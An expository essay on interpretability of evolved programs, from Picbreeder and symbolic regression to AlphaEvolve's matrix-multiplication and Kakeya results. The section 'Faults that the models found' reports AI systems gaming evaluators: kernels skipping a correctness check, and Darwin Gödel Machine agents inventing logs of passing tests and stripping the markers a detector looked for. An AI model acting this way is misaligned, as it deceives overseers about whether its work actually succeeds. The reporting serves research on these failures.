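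In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) train a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal activity, and penalize the first for activity that is hard to reconstruct. When they trained a network this way on the butterfly, it drew nearly the same picture with visibly more regular internals. If this result holds more widely, open-ended search may not be necessary. Two of the four researchers, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also worked on the 2025 comparison, so they are partly revising their own suggestion.

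Their numerical evidence comes from a different task, division modulo 97. A small network built like a language model reached 99 per cent accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps. That count leaves out the work of training the second network. Faster learning also doesn't show that a person could read the result. Kumar and colleagues had warned that compression isn't enough, because the shortest description of a skull might have no part that makes it wink.

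*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) looks for a practical benefit by putting Picbreeder and gradient-trained networks through the same repeated cycle of further training. It concludes that networks with the Picbreeder kind of representation are less likely to lose old abilities while learning new ones. But the gradient-trained network also has a different architecture, so that could explain the difference too. According to Sheppard and colleagues, Earle and others have rebuilt Picbreeder with AI agents in place of the human visitors, which could help show how much the original results depended on human taste.

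### Short programs and restricted languages

A more direct method is to restrict evolution to structures that people can read. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues, 2024) surveys many ways of doing this. For example, learning classifier systems evolve sets of if-then rules, and symbolic regression evolves a formula that fits data.

Evolving rules or formulas doesn't guarantee short results, so researchers usually select for small size too. One method, minimum description length, adds the bits needed to encode the rules to the bits needed to encode their mistakes, and selects the set with the smallest total. If each rule takes 20 bits and each mistake takes 10, two rules that make five mistakes take 90 bits, and nine rules that make none take 180. The method therefore selects the two rules, although they are less accurate. Another method treats accuracy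 and size as separate objectives and keeps every candidate that no other beats on both. The user can then see how much each simplification reduces accuracy.

A grammar restricts the form more tightly. It could require every condition to compare a variable with a number, which would rule out the test "x > x" in the bloated formula described earlier. A typed grammar also tracks the type of value each expression produces, so it can forbid adding a temperature to a yes-or-no answer.

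These restrictions can exclude good solutions that nobody thought of. A grammar without operations on binary digits couldn't have produced Katz and Peled's averaging program. Making the phenotype readable may also make the genotype harder to read. In grammatical evolution, the genotype is a list of numbers that choose which grammar rules to apply, and Zhou and colleagues note that such indirect encodings often outperform direct ones.

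Any problem also has a minimum complexity that a model needs to reach a given accuracy, and no search can avoid this limit. Zhou and Hu (2023), in *Evolutionary Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that a model simple enough to follow may not solve the problem. We then have to accept a less accurate model or explain a complicated one.

### Is a short formula an understandable one?

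Shortness helps, but length alone doesn't determine whether a structure is readable. Wolfson and colleagues recognised binary search only after cutting a program from 50 nodes to 14. Lion's update rule is only three lines long, yet it took a separate mathematical paper to explain what the optimiser was doing. A shopping bill with 20 items is a long formula, but anyone can predict how the total changes if one price rises.

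How a program uses a formula matters too. Calculating 4x(1 − x) once is easy. But if a program repeatedly feeds the result back in, starting between 0 and 1, a change in the tenth decimal place of the starting value typically alters the result completely after about 35 steps. The formula stays the same length, but the effect of a change becomes much harder to predict.

In symbolic regression, a short formula can be easy to understand but misrepresent the process that produced the data. Between 0 and 0.5, sin x and x − x³/6 differ by less than 0.0003, so slightly noisy measurements wouldn't distinguish them, and selecting for short formulas would favour sin x even if x − x³/6 were correct. At x = 3, sin x is 0.14 and x − x³/6 is −1.5.

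Zhou and colleagues describe understandability as subjective, depending on a user's background and experience, which is a good reason not to equate it with the number of nodes. They mention recent work on machine-learned measures of interpretability, which could replace size in the fitness function and might match readers' judgements better. But evolution could still produce formulas that score well without being easy to understand, so people would still have to check that they could use the winning formulas to make correct predictions.

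### Explaining a solution by its patterns

Zhou and colleagues consider it well established that evolutionary methods can produce symbolic models and balance accuracy against simplicity. Evolution can also build a small program that imitates a complicated model, though the program may misrepresent how the original works. The main needs they list include methods that scale to large models, better measures of how good an explanation is, and ways to use feedback from users. They also say the field still has to define how to verify evolved solutions and how much knowledge of the problem a person needs to interpret them.

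Some methods leave the solution as it is and explain why it scores well. *Mining Potentially Explanatory Patterns via Partial Solutions* (Catalano, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024) looks for patterns that good solutions share. A partial solution fixes some values and leaves the others open, so `0**1` covers 0001, 0011, 0101 and 0111. In a staff rota, such a pattern might show that putting two particular people on the same task helps.

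One of their test problems has 20 binary digits in five groups of four, and a solution scores a point for each group that is all ones. We can calculate the average score of random solutions that contain various patterns:

| Digits fixed at 1 | Digits left open | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 0.31 |
| Three from one group | 17 | 0.75 |
| One whole group | 16 | 1.25 |
| Two whole groups | 12 | 2.19 |

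The last pattern combines two separate explanations, but selecting for a high average alone would favour it, or an even longer one. Catalano and colleagues therefore combine three measures: the number of open digits, the average score, and "atomicity", which is high only if every fixed digit depends on the others. Atomicity favours the single group, which is the correct explanation.

Their best version found all the correct patterns in at least 93 per cent of runs on each of three problems. It worked best on a sample of 10,000 random solutions. On the hardest problem, letting that sample evolve for ten generations before looking for patterns cut the success rate from 93 to 51 per cent, probably because useless values spread alongside useful ones, as they did in Avida after a successful mutant took over.

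The researchers also assembled new solutions from the patterns. On the hardest problem, this method regularly found the best possible solution, while an ordinary genetic algorithm almost never did. Both methods had the same number of evaluations, but evaluating a pattern took 50 to 100 times as long as evaluating a solution.

All three problems had known patterns for the method to find, but Catalano and colleagues expect some real scheduling problems to have no simple patterns. They assume that the patterns help users but didn't test this with people. The patterns also describe what the fitness function rewards, not how a solution works inside. For a rota, there may be little more to explain. For a program or a circuit, a pattern could show which instructions or connections tend to raise the score, but we would still need experiments to find out what they do.

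## What changes when a language model writes the variants?

Random mutation isn't biased toward code that people would write, which is one reason evolved programs are hard to read. Since 2023, many researchers have replaced random mutation with large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text and code. Selection works much as before, but the variants now have sensible names, comments and a familiar structure.

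Google DeepMind's FunSearch was an early example of a system in which a language model writes the variants. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits it with one of the first results that a language model helped to produce on an open problem. FunSearch evolved programs that build large cap sets (sets of points with no three in a line) and found better rules for packing items into bins. It evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from the model. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which can evolve a whole file of several hundred lines, in any programming language, from thousands of samples.

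### How a model edits a program

A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator. Each round then has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent and a few other programs from a database of earlier candidates.
2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt, along with any advice or background from the user.
3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a block of existing code and its replacement.
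4. The system applies the edits, and the evaluator runs the new program. Easy tests can come first, so that bad candidates drop out early.
5. The system stores promising programs with their scores, and tries to keep the database varied.

In one illustrative example, a language model is given the task of improving an image classifier. It first writes a paragraph explaining that a larger network with some weight decay should do better, then writes edits that add three blocks of layers and replace the Adam optimiser with AdamW. A random mutation would be very unlikely to make such a coordinated change. But the explanation doesn't affect the score, so an edit can survive even if its explanation is wrong.

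### Can we believe the comments?

Novikov and colleagues print the changes that AlphaEvolve made, over 15 mutations, to a program that searches for fast ways of multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). The program adjusts a large set of numbers by gradient descent. The evolved code is much easier to follow than typical genetic programming output, but some of its comments are wrong.

Two consecutive comments describe how the program chooses its starting values. The first says to use a smaller scale, and the second says to increase the scale slightly for better exploration. The code below them multiplies the scale by 0.2.

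Another comment introduces a "hallucination loss", which is meant to encourage exploration by replacing some of the numbers with random ones. Its real effect is to exempt a random selection of the numbers from two penalties at each step, one for values that aren't close to whole or half numbers and one for large values. The program measures how far its numbers are from a correct scheme before it makes the replacements, so the random numbers only enter these two penalties, and gradient descent can't adjust a number through a penalty that no longer contains it.

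We can therefore predict that changing the size of the random replacements won't change how the program adjusts its numbers. The evolved code nevertheless has a setting for their size, and tries values between 0 and 0.2. This setting is an intron, despite its plausible name. The comment was still useful because it helped us work out what the code might be for and what to check, but a reader who believed it would have misunderstood the mechanism.

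Familiar structure also makes it easier to compare evolved code with earlier work. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2026) describes programs AlphaEvolve wrote to find networks that give bounds on Ramsey numbers, which concern unavoidable patterns in networks. For two of these numbers, the programs start from the same algebraic structures earlier researchers used, then improve them with different search rules.

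Recognisable code isn't always enough to explain a result. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. For most of them, each evolved program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. Early programs tended to make large changes and later ones fine adjustments. The researchers say these programs are not easy to interpret. The last program may explain only the final adjustments, so understanding how the construction came about also requires reading the earlier ones.

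### What do the edits change?

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems that work similarly. The runs covered six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems, and used five language models.

The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. To find out how much such tuning could achieve alone, the researchers took programs from the middle of runs, kept their structure fixed, and used a standard optimisation method to try 24 combinations of settings. Tuning matched or beat the run's final best score in 13 of the 15 cases they compared. Ordinary tuning could therefore have replaced much of the later evolution on these tasks. The sample is small, though, and the result doesn't explain how the runs arrived at structures worth tuning.

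Edits that brought in an outside software library were the most likely to raise the score. But there were only 104 of them, and a language model had labelled them. When a person relabelled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers, the two agreed well overall, but the comparison failed only for this category.

Pelleriti and colleagues also repeated 36 of the steps that had produced a new best program, giving a model the same prompt ten times for each. The replies almost never reproduced the original program, but a typical reply got 76 per cent of the original's score. An analyst who finds a strange detail in the winning program should therefore be slow to assume that it matters, because the same prompt could have led to a program that did nearly as well without it.

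The lineages have their own kind of clutter, which is deleted code that later edits add back. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of added lines were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted earlier.

### An identity with 4,096 parts

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way of multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the schoolbook method. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method recursively to 4-by-4 matrices takes 49.

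Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* writes such schemes in the form

AB = L₁(A)R₁(B)P₁ + L₂(A)R₂(B)P₂ + … + L₄₈(A)R₄₈(B)P₄₈

Each L is a weighted sum of the entries of A, and each R is a weighted sum of the entries of B. Each of the 48 multiplications is an L times an R. The matching P is a table of fixed numbers giving how much of that product to add to each entry of the answer.

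To check the scheme, we pick one entry from each of A, B and the answer. Each has 16 entries, so there are 16³ = 4,096 possible choices. For each choice, we add up the contributions of all 48 terms. In 64 cases, the schoolbook method adds the product of the two chosen entries of A and B to the chosen entry of the answer. The total must be 1 in those cases and 0 in the other 4,032.

Strassen's scheme for 2-by-2 matrices is small enough to show part of the check. Two of its seven products are

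p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)

p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

and the top right entry of the answer is p₁ + p₂. The schoolbook method gives a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

| Product of entries | Contribution of p₁ | Contribution of p₂ | Total | Required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a₁₁b₁₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a₁₂b₂₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a₁₁b₂₂ | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The other 13 products don't occur in either formula, so this entry is right for all matrices.

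The 4-by-4 check involves fewer than 200,000 terms, which a computer can add up almost instantly. It uses no test matrices, so the result can't depend on whether they were representative. But the numbers have to be exact, and gradient descent usually ends with values like 0.4999997. AlphaEvolve's evaluator therefore rounds them to whole or half numbers before it checks the scheme. Epoch AI likewise requires exact fractions instead of decimals. The misleading comments in the search program don't affect the check, because it uses only the finished scheme.

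Claims about the scheme's importance need other evidence. Novikov and colleagues call it the first improvement on Strassen in this setting for 56 years. They acknowledge earlier methods with fewer than 49 multiplications, but those can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. Another AI system had found a scheme with 47, which works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) also mentions that a similar result had been announced before AlphaEvolve's. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, five levels of the new scheme take 48⁵ multiplications where Strassen's takes 49⁵, a saving of about 10 per cent. Whether that makes a program faster also depends on the additions and the hardware, so someone has to measure it.

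### What other people did with the scheme

AlphaEvolve's version uses complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. Dumas and colleagues removed them with a symmetry of matrix multiplication. If U, V and W are matrices with inverses, then

(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W

because V and V⁻¹ cancel. We can therefore transform A and B, apply the scheme, and undo the transformation at the end. This gives a different scheme with the same number of multiplications. Dumas and colleagues found a transformation that leaves only ordinary fractions, so the new scheme works in any number system that allows division by 2.

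*Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) also presents a version without complex numbers, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) reduces the rounding errors that build up in use. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026) studies a family of 48-term schemes with one adjustable number. The family contains infinitely many schemes that the symmetry can't turn into one another. An exhaustive exact check shows that any essentially different 48-term scheme must differ from a given member of the family in at least four terms.

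These results explain some of the scheme's structure, but not why it exists. The University of Lille's catalogue lists 64 symmetries that only reorder its 48 terms, and Dumas and colleagues say the origin of such symmetries is unclear. In August 2026, Epoch AI still listed a scheme with 47 multiplications as an unsolved problem.

### Results that rest on a benchmark

Google has also used AlphaEvolve to write rules for scheduling work in its data centres. Nobody can prove that a scheduling rule is good by checking a mathematical identity. The rule may have done better than the old one on past or simulated workloads, but someone has to measure it again if the mix of jobs changes.

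Code and circuits for chips are a mixed case because correctness and performance are checked separately. Novikov and colleagues report a simplified circuit that is functionally equivalent to the original. Engineers can prove equivalence with the formal methods described earlier, but they still have to estimate or measure the savings in space or power. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a similar split for code that computes on encrypted data. Only programs that the evaluator accepts as correct return to the database, and their speed on the chip affects which survive.

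*MadEvolve* (2026) evolves algorithms for cosmology. We don't know the answers to most questions about the early universe, so these algorithms generally have to be scored on simulated data, where the answers are known. They can therefore have a reality gap, like robot controllers evolved in simulation, and we can't tell how large it is from the improvement on the benchmark.

The programming contests in Pelleriti and colleagues' study show how misleading a public score can be. The researchers took the programs with the best public test scores and scored them again on private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems checked. On one problem, a system's public score improved while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points. Another system gained 1,606 points on the same problem, so the problem alone can't explain the drop.

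### Faults that the models found

Like the simulators and test scripts described earlier, an evaluator for model-written code can contain a fault that lets a program score higher by exploiting it than by doing the task. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit some of their evaluators. Some exploits were possible because the evaluator checked a condition at only a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, a function that must never be negative may be tested at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) would pass this test because it equals 1 at all of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. Other exploits took advantage of unreliable answers from a cheap language model used in the evaluation.

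In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The company reported a median speed-up of 1.34 times across 250 tasks, with speed-ups of 381 and 147 times on two operations. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outsiders failed to confirm the company's claims. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that, in a number of cases, let a kernel avoid the correctness check.

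A kernel that doesn't have to give the right answer can be extremely fast, so the largest speed-ups should have been the first results to check. The median speed-up is less sensitive to a few false results, but it came from the same evaluation.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, evolves coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and edit software. Each agent edits a copy of its own code, and the system tests the new agent on programming tasks. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that the Darwin version replaces this proof with empirical validation.

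This validation produced false signals of success. The developers found that some agents had written logs of passing tests that had never run. The agents then read these logs and continued as if their code worked. The developers tried to evolve agents that did this less, scoring them with a detector for invented logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector looked for, so it could still invent logs without being detected.

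In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), agents couldn't edit the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes later systems in which the procedure for making modifications can also be changed. Their developers will need to prevent the systems from editing at least the evaluator, or scores may rise only because the scoring has become easier.

An evaluator may fail to capture what people want even when no variant exploits it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. They discovered many of these only when they saw the early results.

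### From a construction to a proof

Georgiev and colleagues sometimes ran AlphaEvolve in what they call generalizer mode, where a program has to work for problems of many sizes and its score is an average over them. They found that AlphaEvolve was more likely to find a general and interpretable program when they showed it earlier solutions only for small sizes.

One of the problems concerns Kakeya sets in arithmetic modulo a prime number p, where counting returns to 0 after p − 1. In three dimensions there are p³ points. A Kakeya set must contain a line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. AlphaEvolve found a construction for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, with

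p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points, which we can confirm by listing them. The two leading terms match the best earlier construction, so the improvement is in the smaller terms.

A list of sizes for several primes would not prove the formula for every prime. The researchers gave the program to Deep Think, another AI system from Google, which derived the formula and a proof. They compared the formula with the sizes of the actual sets, then used a third system, AlphaProof, to write out the proof for the proof checker Lean.

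This worked less well in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the researchers checked the proof by hand. The elliptic curves did explain why the error in the approximate formula grows in proportion to p to the power 1.5. The construction also turned out to be the same as one in the literature, apart from a three-dimensional slice and trivial changes of variable.

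For a related problem about Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve produced a construction from complicated surfaces that Deep Think had trouble analysing. The mathematicians improved the construction by replacing these with simpler surfaces, which made it easier to understand, and adding a probabilistic argument. Their version was better than both AlphaEvolve's and the best previously known construction, and Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians, wrote a separate paper about it.

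They also influenced what AlphaEvolve found. For Nikodym sets in two dimensions, it matched a known result only after they told it that a set of that size was possible. It then immediately began to find much smaller sets, and eventually matched the result with several different constructions.

### When the checker evolves too

Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (which predates the paper on Ramsey numbers that shares its title), let AlphaEvolve rewrite the program that checked AlphaEvolve's results. One problem they studied, MAX-4-CUT, asks how to divide the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many connections as possible run between different groups. They proved that guaranteeing 98.7 per cent of the best possible number is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for doing so would also provide fast methods for a huge class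 of problems that have no known fast method. Earlier work had proved this only for guarantees of 98.83 per cent or more.

The proof uses a gadget, a small network that translates constraints from a problem already known to be hard. The final gadget has 19 variables with four possible values each, and checking it involves at least on the order of 4¹⁹ constraints, or about 275 billion. At a billion constraints per second, each candidate would take more than four and a half minutes, which is too slow for a search that must test many.

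The researchers therefore asked AlphaEvolve to make the checker faster while still passing a set of correctness tests. For the final gadget, the new checker was about 10,000 times as fast. Some of the gain came from a method called branch and bound, which rules out many constraints at once.

The researchers read the new checker's code because it might have been correct only on the artificial gadgets in its tests. They also checked the final gadgets with a brute-force program that goes through every constraint. A human-written argument then extends the result from one gadget to networks of every size. An unnoticed fault in the fast checker could have rejected good gadgets or steered the search toward bad ones, but the brute-force check would have kept an invalid gadget out of the proof.
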